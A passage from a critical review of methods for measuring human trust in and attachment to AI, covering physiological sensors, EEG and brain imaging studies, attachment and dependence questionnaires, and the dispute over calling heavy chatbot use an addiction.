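Rindfuss and colleagues collected 2,304 trust ratings, which sounds like a large study. But the ratings came from 12 people, who each did four sessions of six trials with eight ratings per trial (12 × 4 × 6 × 8 = 2,304). Like repeated answers from one reviewer, these ratings are worth less than the same number of independent ones. For estimating an average, a common formula shows how much less:

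effective number of observations = total ÷ (1 + (ratings per person − 1) × correlation between one person's ratings)

If that correlation were 0.5, the 2,304 ratings would carry about as much information as 24 independent ones (2,304 ÷ 96.5). Doubling the number of ratings from the same 12 people would hardly change this figure, while recruiting 12 more people would double it.

The researchers allowed at most one feature for every five observations to guard against overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its data. With 1,920 ratings, that rule allows up to 384 features. But a feature such as age or personality stays the same throughout the study, so the model has only 12 values of it to learn from.

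The researchers measured success with Q², which compares the model's errors on held-back data with the errors from always guessing the average:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average)

The model's mean Q² was 0.64, so its squared errors were 64% smaller than those from always guessing the average. This is a good result for the test used, which held back one trial in six from each session. For each trial it predicted, the model had been trained on five others from the same person on the same day with the same system.

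A model can do well on such a test by learning each person's usual rating. Age and survey answers together could be enough to identify each of the 12 people. If one participant usually sets the slider near 0.8, the model can predict 0.8 for her without learning how trust affects the body. If half of the variation in ratings is between sessions, because both the people and the systems they worked with differ, predicting each session's average would give a Q² of about 0.5 without any sensors. The sensors would then account only for the improvement from 0.5 to 0.64.

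Testing the model on new people prevents this. The researcher trains it on 11 participants, tests it on the twelfth, and repeats until each participant has been the one left out. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that future work should test their model on people whose data it was not trained on.

Testing a model on the people whose data trained it is legitimate if the organisation plans to calibrate the model for each user. For example, a pilot could wear the sensors and rate her trust for a few sessions before the software starts predicting it. But the test trials should come from a later day, as they would in real use. Trials picked at random from the same sessions share the day's mood, room temperature and electrode placement with the training trials.

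The same problem can arise within a single recording. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) had 30 people take turns with a robot arm to stack blocks and rate their trust after each block. They cut the heart and skin recordings into three-second windows and gave all the windows between two ratings the same trust score. If some of those windows are used for training and their neighbours for testing, a model can predict the score by recognising which stretch of the recording a window came from. The researchers do not report how they divided the windows, or whether they tested the model on new people.

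### Comparing accuracy with the most common answer

A model's accuracy means little until we know how often it would be right if it gave the same answer every time. *Psychophysiological Modelling of Trust in Technology* (Ajenaghughrure, Sousa and Lamas, 2021) provides an example. In the study, 31 people rode in a virtual self-driving car that repeatedly met obstacles. The researchers labelled a moment as high trust if the participant left the joystick alone and low trust if the participant took over. They then trained a separate model on each signal, using data from the first four seconds after the obstacle appeared.

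The EDA model was right 56.7% of the time and the heart model 56.5%. Both had learned only to predict "high trust" in every case, so their accuracy just reflected how often participants left the joystick alone, which was about 57% of the time. The researchers suggest that four seconds may be too short for slow signals like EDA. The gaze model was slightly less accurate, at 55.4%, but it used features such as pupil size and eye position, not what people were looking at.

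The EEG model reached 79.8%, well above 57%. However, the researchers pooled everyone's trials before setting aside a fifth for testing, so the model had already been trained on other trials from the same people. It may also have detected people moving a hand, or preparing to, rather than trust. Low trust meant moving a joystick, which people did after about four seconds on average, and several of the chosen features came from electrodes roughly over the brain areas that control the hands.

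*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2025) reports an accuracy of 83% from face video and skin conductance. Sixty people used an app about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and chose between recommendations from an AI and from a human. The test set contained only 12 decisions, of which the model predicted 10 correctly. People had chosen the AI in eight of the 12, so always answering "AI" would have scored 67%.

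The paper's baseline always gave the less common answer and scored 33%, which makes the model look much better than it is. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 67%. The model got 10 of 12 cases right, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 55% to 95%, which includes 67%. Face video alone also got 10 right, so adding skin conductance produced no more correct answers.

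The 73% accuracy in the health-information study is more convincing. Sun and colleagues split trust scores at the median, so always guessing the most common answer should be right about half the time. They also tested the model on each person after training it on the others. The best result came from gaze alone, and adding heart and skin measures did not improve it. This explains how the model could work although no heart or skin measure correlated with trust.

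Even so, 73% was the highest of 20 results, from ten kinds of model each tested with and without the heart and skin measures. With gaze alone, the ten models scored between 51% and 73%. Choosing the best model after seeing the scores makes it look a little better than it would on new data.

| Study | People | What counted as trust | Accuracy | Most common answer | Tested on new people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
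| Sun and colleagues, gaze | 40 | Rating above the median | 73% | About 50% | Yes |
| Ajenaghughrure and colleagues, EEG | 31 | Leaving the joystick alone | 80% | 57% | No |
| Ajenaghughrure and colleagues, EDA | 31 | Leaving the joystick alone | 57% | 57% | No |
| Shamszare and Choudhury, face and EDA | 60 | Choosing an AI's advice over a human's | 83% (10 of 12) | 67% | Yes, but only 12 |
| Guo and colleagues, heart, skin, muscle and task performance | 30 | Low, medium or high rating | 81% | Not stated | Not stated |

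An accuracy of 73% would also produce many false alarms. Suppose people trust an AI too much in 10 of every 100 decisions, and software tries to warn them when they do. If the software is right 73% of the time, both when people trust the AI too much and when they don't, it will catch about 7 of the 10 cases and wrongly warn people in about 24 of the other 90. More than three-quarters of its warnings would be mistaken, and users would soon learn to ignore them. Real software would probably do worse, because a sensor on the user can't measure whether the AI deserves the trust.

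### A model inherits the faults of its labels

Sun and colleagues hope that bodily signals could help verify what people say about their trust. A model trained on people's ratings can't do this on its own, because it learns to reproduce those ratings. Suppose nurses trust a diagnostic tool but say they don't because their supervisor dislikes it. A model trained on their answers will classify the bodily signs of trust as distrust, and the better it predicts their answers, the more often it will be wrong about their trust. The same problem arises when respondents misread an item or give high ratings to everything.

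Trust labels can also vary with some other state. In the block-stacking study, the researchers made the task harder by letting participants see the blocks only through cameras, and then by turning the camera image upside down. As the task got harder, participants reported a higher workload and trusted the robot more, perhaps because they were glad of the help. A model could therefore get many trust levels right by detecting strain, but it might be wrong in a job where hard work makes people more suspicious of the machine.

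Using behaviour as the label avoids the faults of questionnaires, but the model then predicts reliance instead of trust. Choosing an AI's advice over a human's also depends on what the person thinks of the human.

The most useful check is for criterion validity, such as whether the model's output predicts which known AI errors a hospital's radiologists miss. The hospital should also test whether a single trust question predicts the misses just as well. If it does, the hospital can avoid buying sensors, losing data when they fail to record properly (Sun and colleagues had to discard the skin-conductance data of 6 of their 40 participants) and dealing with the legal limits on monitoring workers.

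### People who use or lose an AI companion

Research on bodily signals and trust has concentrated on cars, robots and sources of information. *Measuring Trust with Psychophysiological Signals* lists 51 studies from before May 2019, and none of their titles mentions an AI companion. The newer experiments on health information, satellite data, block stacking and medical advice did not involve one. Physiological recordings of people talking to an AI companion, or after losing one, seem to be rare at best, so there is little basis for inferring attachment from smartwatch data.

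Electrodermal activity and heart rate might suit the study of attachment better than the study of trust, because they track arousal, which is closer to distress than to distrust. But they could not identify the cause of the distress. When a companion app shuts down, a user's heart may race because she has lost what she saw as a partner, lost two years of saved conversations, or just paid for another month. A study would need to compare her reaction with those of people who lose an equally useful app they feel nothing for, and ask her what she misses.

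## Reading trust and attachment from brain activity

Bodily signals such as heart rate have many causes, so some researchers look for trust in brain activity instead. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, argue that imaging may distinguish those causes because it can show which parts of the brain are active. This would help if some pattern of activity usually accompanied trust, or attachment, and rarely occurred without it.

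### What each method records

| Method | What it records | Speed | Precision | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Tiny voltages at the scalp from many brain cells acting together | Milliseconds | Several centimetres, because the skull blurs the signal | Wears a cap of electrodes, sits fairly still and sees many similar events |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface, using light shone through the scalp | Seconds | A few centimetres, outer surface only | Wears a cap or headband and can work at a desk or move about |
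| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Oxygen in the blood throughout the brain | Seconds | Millimetres | Lies still in a scanner and presses buttons |
| Structural MRI | The brain's anatomy, such as the density of grey matter | One image over several minutes | Millimetres | Lies still and does nothing |

Some trust classifiers use EEG. If a chatbot shows a wrong answer and corrects it two seconds later, EEG can separate the brain's response to the mistake from its response to the correction, but it gives only a rough idea of where in the brain each arose. fMRI can locate activity much better, but blood flow takes about five seconds to peak after brain activity, so the two responses would largely overlap.

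fMRI also requires the least natural setting. Chen, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Objective Risk in Trust Decisions Under Varying Social Distance*, had 23 students play a version of the trust game in which their partners were described as other students. They lay in a scanner with foam around their heads, watched a screen through a mirror and had 1.5 seconds to make each choice with a button. The scanner took one image every two seconds. Three students moved their heads too much, so the imaging results come from 20.

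### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

The brain's electrical response to one event is usually too small to see among everything else the brain is doing. EEG researchers therefore repeat the event many times and average the recordings. The result is an event-related potential (ERP). Random noise shrinks as the number of trials grows:

noise in the average = noise in one trial ÷ √(number of trials)

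If the noise in one trial is 10 microvolts, a response of 5 microvolts is hard to detect. Averaging 16 trials reduces the noise to 2.5 microvolts, and averaging 43 reduces it to about 1.5.

Much of the ERP research on mistakes uses the flanker task, in which people see a row of arrows and press a key to show which way the middle one points. The arrows beside it may point the other way, which causes mistakes. Within a tenth of a second of a mistake, the voltage at the scalp dips. A positive wave called the error positivity follows, which researchers usually link to noticing the mistake. Similar responses occur when people watch someone else make a mistake.

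In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) tested whether an algorithm's mistakes have the same effect. People alternated between doing the flanker task and watching four algorithms do it. Viewers saw an arrow, and then a circle lit up on the side the algorithm had chosen. Two of the algorithms were right 90% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. According to a cover story, top programmers had written one algorithm of each kind and poor programmers had written the other. After each block of 160 trials, viewers rated how much they trusted the algorithm to identify the target, on a scale from 0 to 9.

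In the 19 people analysed, the algorithms' mistakes produced both the early dip and the error positivity. The dip was about the same size for all four algorithms, but the error positivity was larger when the more accurate algorithms made mistakes. On average, mistakes by the 90% algorithms raised the voltage 6.1 microvolts above the level for their correct answers, compared with 2.4 microvolts for the 60% algorithms. The cover story made no detectable difference.

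The error positivity also grew with stated trust (p = 0.01), which de Visser and colleagues took as evidence that it could be used to measure trust without a questionnaire. The link was fairly weak, since the response was only about 0.18 standard deviations larger when trust was one standard deviation higher.

The analysis also left out the algorithm's accuracy, which could produce the link by itself. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 8 for the 90% accurate algorithms and 4 for the 60% accurate ones, and that rare mistakes are more surprising, which enlarges the error positivity. High trust and large responses will then occur in the same blocks, even if trust has no effect on the brain's response. To rule this out, researchers have to compare people who watched equally accurate algorithms.

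### A second attempt with letters

Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*. They adapted the task for 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They replaced the arrows with the letters S and H so they could tell some people that an algorithm was better at one letter than the other. In "biased" blocks with an overall accuracy of 60%, for example, the algorithm was right 80% of the time for one letter and 40% for the other.

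| | de Visser and colleagues | Stites and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19 analysed, average age 22 | 24, average age 40 |
| What they watched | An arrow, then a light on the side the algorithm chose | A letter, then the letter the algorithm chose |
| Mistakes by each 90% algorithm | About 48, of which 43 were usable | 16, before unusable trials were removed |
| Early dip after mistakes | Yes | No |
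| Error positivity after mistakes | Yes, and larger for more accurate algorithms | Yes, but no detectable difference by accuracy |
| When they measured it | 286–346 milliseconds after the algorithm's answer | 200–250 milliseconds after the algorithm's answer |
| Later positive wave | Not reported | Yes, and larger for more accurate algorithms |
| Link with stated trust | Larger error positivity with higher trust | None for error positivity; smaller later wave with higher trust in one of four conditions |

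The replication was partly successful. People's brains again responded to an algorithm's mistakes, and rarer mistakes again produced a larger response, but in a later wave that Stites and colleagues had not predicted. They did not replicate the result that matters most for measurement, that the error positivity varies with accuracy and with trust.

But the second study differed too much from the first to refute it. The two time windows for the error positivity do not overlap, so the teams may have given the same name to different responses. The electrodes also differed slightly, and the second team's averages were noisier because they had a third as many mistakes per algorithm. Their test of whether accuracy affected the error positivity gave a p-value of 0.14, which does not rule out a real effect. I would call the second study a failure to extend the result to a similar task. A direct replication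 would keep the first study's arrows, electrode and time window, and recruit many more people.

The one significant correlation between an ERP component and trust is weak evidence that the two are related. Stites and colleagues correlated trust with three ERP components in each of four conditions, for 12 tests in total. Only the later wave in the biased 60% condition correlated significantly with trust (r = −0.49), with a p-value of 0.032 after correction for multiple tests. The uncorrected p-value was about 0.016, so the correction only doubled it. With four tests per component, the correction should have multiplied it by four, to about 0.064, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

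The two studies also explain their links with trust in opposite ways. De Visser and colleagues suggest that mistakes stand out more to people who trust the algorithm, so a large response goes with high trust. Stites and colleagues suggest that people who respond weakly to mistakes are slower to lower their opinion of the algorithm, so a small response goes with high trust. Both explanations are plausible and could be true at different times. Someone might be startled by the first mistake because she trusted the algorithm, then trust it less as a result. Until researchers know which effect is stronger in a given task, they can't tell whether a large response means high or low trust.

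Asking people revealed one difference that EEG did not. After the biased 60% block, participants rated the algorithm as more trustworthy for the letter it handled better than for the other, but no ERP component differed between the two letters.

Neither experiment asked participants to act on the algorithm's answers, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The ratings may therefore reflect confidence rather than trust, by the standard Vereschak and colleagues propose.

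ERPs may be more useful for studying which AI mistakes people notice, as Stites and colleagues recommend. Researchers would still need to know exactly when each mistake appears, which is easy when a circle lights up but harder when a chatbot makes a false claim halfway through a paragraph that the user reads at her own pace.

### When nobody knows whether the AI is wrong

Mistakes in the flanker task are obvious, unlike many mistakes by real AI systems. In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, Roeder and colleagues used a more ambiguous task. Thirty-four people judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, then saw what they believed was an AI's independent verdict, which the researchers had programmed to disagree with them at random in 25% of trials. Participants periodically rated how reliable the AI was.

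Disagreement with the AI produced a series of ERP components similar to those that follow surprising events. But the activity that varied with changes in people's ratings came earlier, before they had pressed a key to give their own verdict or seen the AI's. So it can't be a reaction to the AI's verdict, and might reflect how sure people were of their own judgement.

The study's peer reviewers doubted that it measured trust. Participants did no better than chance at judging the faces, so they could not tell from a disagreement whether they or the AI was right. The study also had no comparison condition without an AI. Roeder and colleagues reply that participants believed the AI was genuine, and plan to analyse interviews to show that participants took the task seriously. The interviews could address the concern that people were pressing keys at random, but they would not show that the brain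 responses are specific to AI, because a disagreement with another person or a coin toss might produce the same responses.

### Blood flow, anatomy and trust in AI

Near-infrared caps are practical for people working with an AI. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (2022) describes an experiment in which two people worked with an AI agent that placed pins, which they could move if they disagreed. The researchers used about 15 seconds of brain activity, recorded after the agent placed a pin, to predict whether people would leave it there. They hoped software could use such predictions to remind people how confident the agent was in its decision.

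They tried to predict reliance, although they called it trust. *Neural Correlates of Variations in Human Trust in Human-like Machines* (2019) has the same problem, since it inferred trust from how often people overrode a machine they were supervising.

Studies that manipulated trust in automation have found related brain activity in different places. In the eleven studies that Hopko and Mehta reviewed, the locations ranged from the front of the head to the back. An fMRI study of luggage screening found differences in areas that included the frontal lobes and the visual cortex. Another, of alerts about aircraft conflicts, found them in deeper areas such as the amygdala. The tasks differed so much that a common pattern could still exist, but these results give no basis for choosing one region to monitor.

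A structural MRI study in China looked for a link between trust and brain anatomy rather than brain activity. Ninety young men rated their trust in AI generally and in eight products, including Siri, a self-driving car and several human-like robots. They also answered questions about their trust in other people. The researchers compared these scores with grey matter density in four brain networks. Men who trusted other people more had slightly less dense grey matter in one network. Trust in AI was not significantly related to density in any of the four networks and was also unrelated to trust in people.

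With 90 participants, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3 but could easily have missed a smaller one. The link with trust in people is also uncertain, because an earlier American study found that more trusting people had more grey matter, in different regions. Brain anatomy is an unpromising measure of trust in AI in any case, because grey matter density won't change measurably in the few hours it can take a user to lose trust in a chatbot that invents a reference.

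Finding no difference in brain activity doesn't show that people feel the same way about machines and humans either. In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) showed 39 adults photographs of human and robot faces, some of them pricked by a needle. The adults rated human and robot pain differently, but near-infrared recordings from the front of the brain showed no significant difference, so the ratings evidently captured something that the recordings missed.

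### Remembering a boyfriend and a virtual agent

Brain research on attachment to AI is even scarcer. In the closest study, *Falling in love with AI virtual agents*, Jin and colleagues ran two experiments with female university students in China. In the first, 117 students interacted with a male virtual character who played a sympathetic former friend. Some only read his lines, while others conversed with him, with a language model generating his replies. The students reported the most romantic interest when the character was both attractive and able to converse.

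The second experiment recorded the brain activity of 42 women with boyfriends as they recalled memories of their boyfriends and of attractive virtual agents that varied in how interactive they were (Hedrih, 2026, *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings for AI*). Recalling more interactive agents was associated with more activity in several regions, including parts of the brain involved in planning, touch and vision, and less activity in the supramarginal gyrus, a region towards the back and side of the brain.

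Hedrih reports that highly interactive agents trigger brain patterns "very similar" to those of real romantic love. Jin and colleagues summarize their own results more cautiously, describing differences between more and less interactive agents but no match between agents and boyfriends. Even a match would be hard to interpret, because remembering any attractive man one has talked to might produce some of the same activity.

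Memory could also explain the difference between agents. If the less interactive agents only supplied text to read, as in the first experiment, the women would remember reading that text rather than having a conversation. Recalling a conversation probably involves more imagery and more thought about what each party said than recalling text does, whether or not the person feels any affection.

Romantic interest after a short session also does not amount to attachment. The women had no long history with the agents, and the experiment did not test whether the women turned to the agents for comfort or missed them afterwards. A more informative study would recruit long-term users of a companion app and have each recall her own companion, an equally familiar chatbot she uses for work, and a close friend. If her response to the companion was closer to her response to the friend than to the work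 chatbot, familiarity with chatbots could not explain the result.

### Why an active region doesn't identify a feeling

According to Hedrih, the supramarginal gyrus helps people tell their own emotions from other people's. The researchers suspect that its lower activity means the women were projecting their own feelings onto the agent. But in Chen and colleagues' trust game, activity in the same region varied with the risk of losing points. The region takes part in many mental processes, so its activity doesn't show that the students playing the game were confusing their emotions with someone else's, or that the women were thinking about risk.

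The psychologist Russell Poldrack drew attention to this problem in 2006. Researchers usually know something like "when people feel X, this region is often active". Reverse inference is the step from there to "this region is active, so the person feels X". Bayes' rule shows how strong that step is:

P(attached | active) = P(active | attached) × P(attached) ÷ P(active)

P(attached | active) is the probability that a person is attached, given that the region is active. Suppose 10 of 100 users are attached to a companion app. When the users think about the app, a brain region becomes active in 8 of those 10 and in 36 of the other 90, perhaps because they are recalling a vivid conversation. The region is then active in 44 people, 8 of whom are attached, so P(attached | active) is about 18%, compared with 10% before seeing the activity. Most users identified this way would not be attached.

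If the region became active in only 4 of the 90 unattached users, the probability would be 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. The probability therefore depends most on how rarely the region becomes active in unattached users, which a study that scans only attached users can't measure.

Trust research has the same difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' game, students could keep 10 points or trust a partner and receive either 0 or 20. They were told that a zero could come from the partner keeping the points or from a failed die roll. They trusted in 70% of low-risk rounds and 29% of high-risk ones. Brain activity differed between trusting and not trusting, but the difference could have been a response to gambling. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the task can't fully separate trust from general processing of risk and value.

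Researchers can also misinterpret brain activity by relying on what a region is usually associated with. Caltech's *Assessing Others* describes research in which people judged the expertise of other people and of computer algorithms. Brain regions associated with thinking about other minds responded to the algorithms too. These regions may help people keep track of how good any adviser is, so their activity doesn't show that participants believed the algorithms had minds.

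### Whether whole patterns do better

Some researchers reply that reverse inference is weak mainly when it relies on a single region. Researchers can train a statistical model to recognize a pattern of activity across thousands of points in the brain, and two mental states that activate the same region may still produce different patterns within it. They can then test the model on new people and replace the made-up numbers above with measured rates of how often the pattern appears in people who are attached and in people who are not.

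I find this reply convincing up to a point, but it depends on who is in the comparison group. If researchers compared devoted users of a companion app with people who had hardly used one, a model could score well by detecting vivid memories rather than attachment. The comparison group should include people who have had equally long conversations with an app but wouldn't miss it. The model would also reproduce any faults in the questionnaire used to classify people as attached, as models of bodily signals do.

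For trust, the most likely rival explanation is surprise. Stites and colleagues suggest studying AI outputs that are unexpected but correct. The flanker task could easily provide these with an algorithm that is wrong 90% of the time. Its correct answers would be rare, and few viewers would trust it. If those answers produced as large a late wave as a good algorithm's rare mistakes, the wave would be a sign of surprise. A model that used the wave to detect trust would then fail whenever a bad system unexpectedly got something right.

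## Choosing a questionnaire for attachment to AI

No bodily signal or brain recording can yet show that someone is attached to an AI, so researchers mostly ask people about their attachment. Since 2024 they have published more than a dozen questionnaires on attachment to AI, love for it, dependence on it or addiction to it. A questionnaire's name is a poor guide to what it measures, and two unrelated 15-item questionnaires are both called the AI Attachment Scale.

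Two questionnaires are called the AI Attachment Scale, so a study that reports scores on it without naming the developers could have used either one. *Attachment to artificial intelligence* (Kasturiratna and Hartanto, 2025) presents the first, developed in five studies with 1,259 people in Singapore and the United States. Its three parts are emotional closeness, social substitution (turning to AI in place of people) and normative regard. Cheng and Yu (2026) developed the second with samples of 531 and 375 people. Its parts are emotional support, separation distress and secure base, which match three of the four classic signs of attachment.

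### What the questions ask

The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) has only seven questions, which Yang and Oshio (2025) adapted from questionnaires about attachment to people and pets. Four measure attachment anxiety, such as needing shows of affection from AI to feel accepted. Three measure avoidance, such as discomfort with opening up to AI.

Anxiety and avoidance are styles of attachment, and neither shows whether a bond exists. Someone securely attached to a companion app should score low on both, as a happily married person probably would when asked about their spouse. But someone who chats openly with a bot and would hardly notice if it disappeared might also score low on both. A high avoidance score is ambiguous too, since it could come from worries about privacy.

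Before writing the scale, Yang and Oshio asked 56 people in China more directly about the signs of attachment. Forty-two counted on AI for advice, but only 11 wanted to be with it when they were upset. The researchers counted AI as a safe haven for the 77% who said yes to either question. The 11 people (20%) are better evidence, because asking for advice isn't the same as seeking comfort. The paper also gives 75% for the share who used AI as a secure base, which can't be right. Only 9 and 22 people said yes to the two secure base questions, so at most 31 of the 56 (55%) could have qualified. Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025), which announced the research, cautions that the findings don't mean people are forming genuine emotional attachments to AI.

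*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) measures two kinds of dependency on language models, with six questions for each. Instrumental dependency includes feeling uneasy about making decisions without the model. Relationship dependency includes treating the model as a genuine companion. The researchers describe relationship dependency as a tendency to see the model as more than a tool, not as emotional attachment in the traditional sense.

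*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents the 20-item Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), based on interviews with 52 people who had emotional ties to a chatbot, 35 of whom described a romance. It covers separation anxiety, emotional investment, romantic intimacy and "emotional realism", the feeling that the relationship is genuine. The first two are close to attachment, while emotional realism partly measures beliefs about what the AI is.

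*Measuring Love Toward AI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers six styles of love in 24 questions. In this adaptation for AI, passionate love means attraction to the AI's appearance, and practical love means valuing its help. People could score high on practical love simply because they find a chatbot useful. The shortest new scale, from *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026), has five questions intended to separate emotional dependence from task use and time spent.

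Other researchers take their questions from addiction research. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* uses five questions adapted from a smartphone addiction scale. The table sorts some sample questions by subject and gives a reason someone with no attachment might still agree with them.

| Subject | Question in brief | Source | Why an unattached person might agree |
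|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment anxiety | Wishes the AI's feelings were as strong as their own | EHARS | Few obvious reasons |
| Comfort | Feels less alone when they need to talk | LLM-D12, relationship | Any chatbot would do |
| Anthropomorphism | Believes the AI's care is sincere | HAABI, draft question | Holds this belief about an AI they rarely use |
| Liking | Feels more rewarded when doing tasks with it | LLM-D12, instrumental | It makes work more pleasant |
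| Amount of use | Loses track of time while using it | LLM-D12, instrumental | The work is absorbing |
| Addiction | Tried to cut down and failed | Smartphone-based scale | Their job requires it |
| Distress without access | Feels anxious and upset when unable to use AI | Smartphone-based scale | They have a deadline |

None of these questions tests whether the person sees the AI as replaceable, although attachment concerns one particular partner. *A Measurement Toolkit for Assessing Emotional and Relational Engagement With AI* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) includes a scale of how unique people find interaction with AI. That may come closer to measuring replaceability, but someone can find AI unlike anything else and still switch happily from one chatbot to another. A researcher could ask whether people agree that "another AI could take [name]'s place".

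### What consistency and factor analysis show

The relationship half of the LLM-D12 has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91. Two of its six questions are nearly the same. One asks whether the model helps people feel less alone when they need to talk to someone, and the other asks whether it helps them feel less alone and reduces their need to talk to others. The factor analysis implies that answers to the two correlate at about 0.87.

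Dropping either question would lower alpha only to about 0.88, so the repetition isn't the main reason for the high consistency. The repetition has more effect on what the score means. The underlying factor explains 86–89% of the variance in the two "less alone" questions, but only 42% in the question about using the model solely as a tool. "Relationship dependency" therefore largely measures relief from loneliness, which any available chatbot might provide.

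Yankouskaya and colleagues also tested whether their two kinds of dependency are distinct. By one common criterion, each factor should explain more of the variance in its own questions than it shares with the other factor. Instrumental dependency barely met this criterion, at 50.4% against 50.3%. A two-factor model fit the data much better than a one-factor model, so the questions do form two groups. But this doesn't show that people who score high on the relationship questions have a bond with the AI.

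Factor analysis of the love scale provides little evidence about whether a bond exists. Li and colleagues told participants who had never had an AI lover to imagine one, including 199 of the 311 people in the sample used to confirm the scale's structure. The six-factor model still fit well (CFI 0.957, RMSEA 0.050). Participants who imagined a lover also scored slightly higher on obsessive love than those with real experience (p = 0.028). Li and colleagues count this as evidence that the scale can distinguish the two groups, but it also means that a high score for obsessive love does not indicate an actual relationship.

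Researchers often improve the fit by dropping negatively worded questions. Yankouskaya and colleagues removed seven of their eight, and Chen, Xue and colleagues removed all of theirs because those questions formed a separate group. This makes the remaining questions more consistent, but people who tend to agree with everything will then get high scores.

### Checking the scores against something else

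Most validation studies compare two questionnaires that the same people fill in at one sitting. HAABI scores correlated at 0.54 with anxiety on the EHARS, so the two share about 29% of their variance. HAABI scores also correlated at 0.44 with the share of conversations that people described as emotional, and at 0.27 with the time people said they spent with AI each day. This is the right pattern for a measure of bonding, but all the figures come from self-reports.

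HAABI scores also differed clearly between groups of users. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who called their AI a tool or assistant averaged 2.2, those who called it a confidant averaged 3.6, and those who called it a friend, partner or family member averaged 4.2. However, choosing "romantic partner" from a list is close to answering the inventory's questions about romance, so the result shows that people describe their relationship consistently whether they choose a label or answer the inventory.

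A similar overlap affects the link between HAABI scores and wellbeing. HAABI scores explained a further 10% of the variance in "AI-related flourishing" after allowing for EHARS scores, reported use and the AI's perceived emotional abilities. But one flourishing item is about whether interacting with the AI gives life meaning and purpose, and attached users are very likely to agree that it does. HAABI scores explained less than a further 1% of the variance in the AI's perceived emotional abilities after allowing for EHARS scores and use.

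Evidence from recorded behaviour is scarce. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all relied on surveys, and only one used an observation rubric. Cheng and Yu report that attachment predicts "behavioural outcomes", but they measured intentions. The separation questions in these scales also ask people to predict or recall their distress, which may differ from what researchers observe when people lose access.

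Yang and Oshio expected people with more attachment anxiety to report using AI more often, but the correlation was −0.03. Their measure counted how many times a week people used AI, up to seven, so it couldn't distinguish asking AI one question a day from talking to it for five hours a day. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the scale.

For most of these scales, there is little evidence about how stable scores are over time. Kasturiratna and Hartanto report high consistency on retesting. When 108 people took the EHARS twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.69 for both anxiety and avoidance. If nobody's attachment changed in that month, the typical random error in one person's anxiety score is about 0.7 points on the 7-point scale, so a one-point rise in one user's score after an app update could easily be noise.

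Heavy users of companion apps are also rare in these samples. The 526 people in the LLM-D12 sample used language models often, but on average they disagreed that a model made them feel less alone (2.4 on a scale from 1 to 6). The HAABI's questions came from people with emotional ties to a chatbot, yet only 125 of the 673 people in the later survey mainly used role-play apps. Those people scored higher than users of general chatbots. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) developed a scale for AI companions and asked participants which platforms and how many companions they used. The scale measures the quality of companionship rather than attachment, and Banks also validated it mainly against other questionnaire items.

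### The dispute over addiction

The questions in many dependence scales come from research on addiction to other things. Dagnino and colleagues found scales adapted from questionnaires about social media, smartphones and computers. One study of a companion chatbot used seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. Using such a scale means assuming that heavy AI use has the same structure as an addiction.

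These questionnaires also tend to mix different things in one score. Dagnino and colleagues describe a study that used a single score for finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, seeing it as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. A student who likes ChatGPT's answers and a lonely person who confides in it every night could get the same score.

Researchers disagree about what a given scale covers. Yankouskaya and colleagues say the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale measures information seeking, task use and intensity, but not the emotional side. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* includes emotional support in what the scale covers, and interprets the scores as a degree of reliance rather than as evidence of addiction. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* adds compulsive consultation.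 *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency* adapts its questions from an internet addiction test but defines the result as functional reliance, not addiction.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, oppose the addiction label altogether. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that research on chatbots doesn't provide it. They worry that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. Their objection is strongest for questions that a contented user could easily agree with. For example, anxiety about an outage before a deadline is a response to a practical problem rather than a sign of addiction.

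The case for screening early is that waiting for conclusive research could leave people without help. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots to drugs, which many people can use safely but which destroy some lives, and says that some users have lost relationships with other people or lost touch with reality. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who role-played for about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and improved over the next ten days. A screening programme would look for harm like this, though one case can't show how common it is or how much of it was due to the chatbot rather than his depression.

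Vasiliu also cites a survey of Chinese adolescents that classed 17% as dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later. These figures are less alarming than they look, because they depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. The number of participants also fell from 5,057 to 3,843, so some of the rise could be due to who stayed in the study. Vasiliu concludes that clinicians should watch for distress, loss of control and impaired functioning, but that no established disorder exists.

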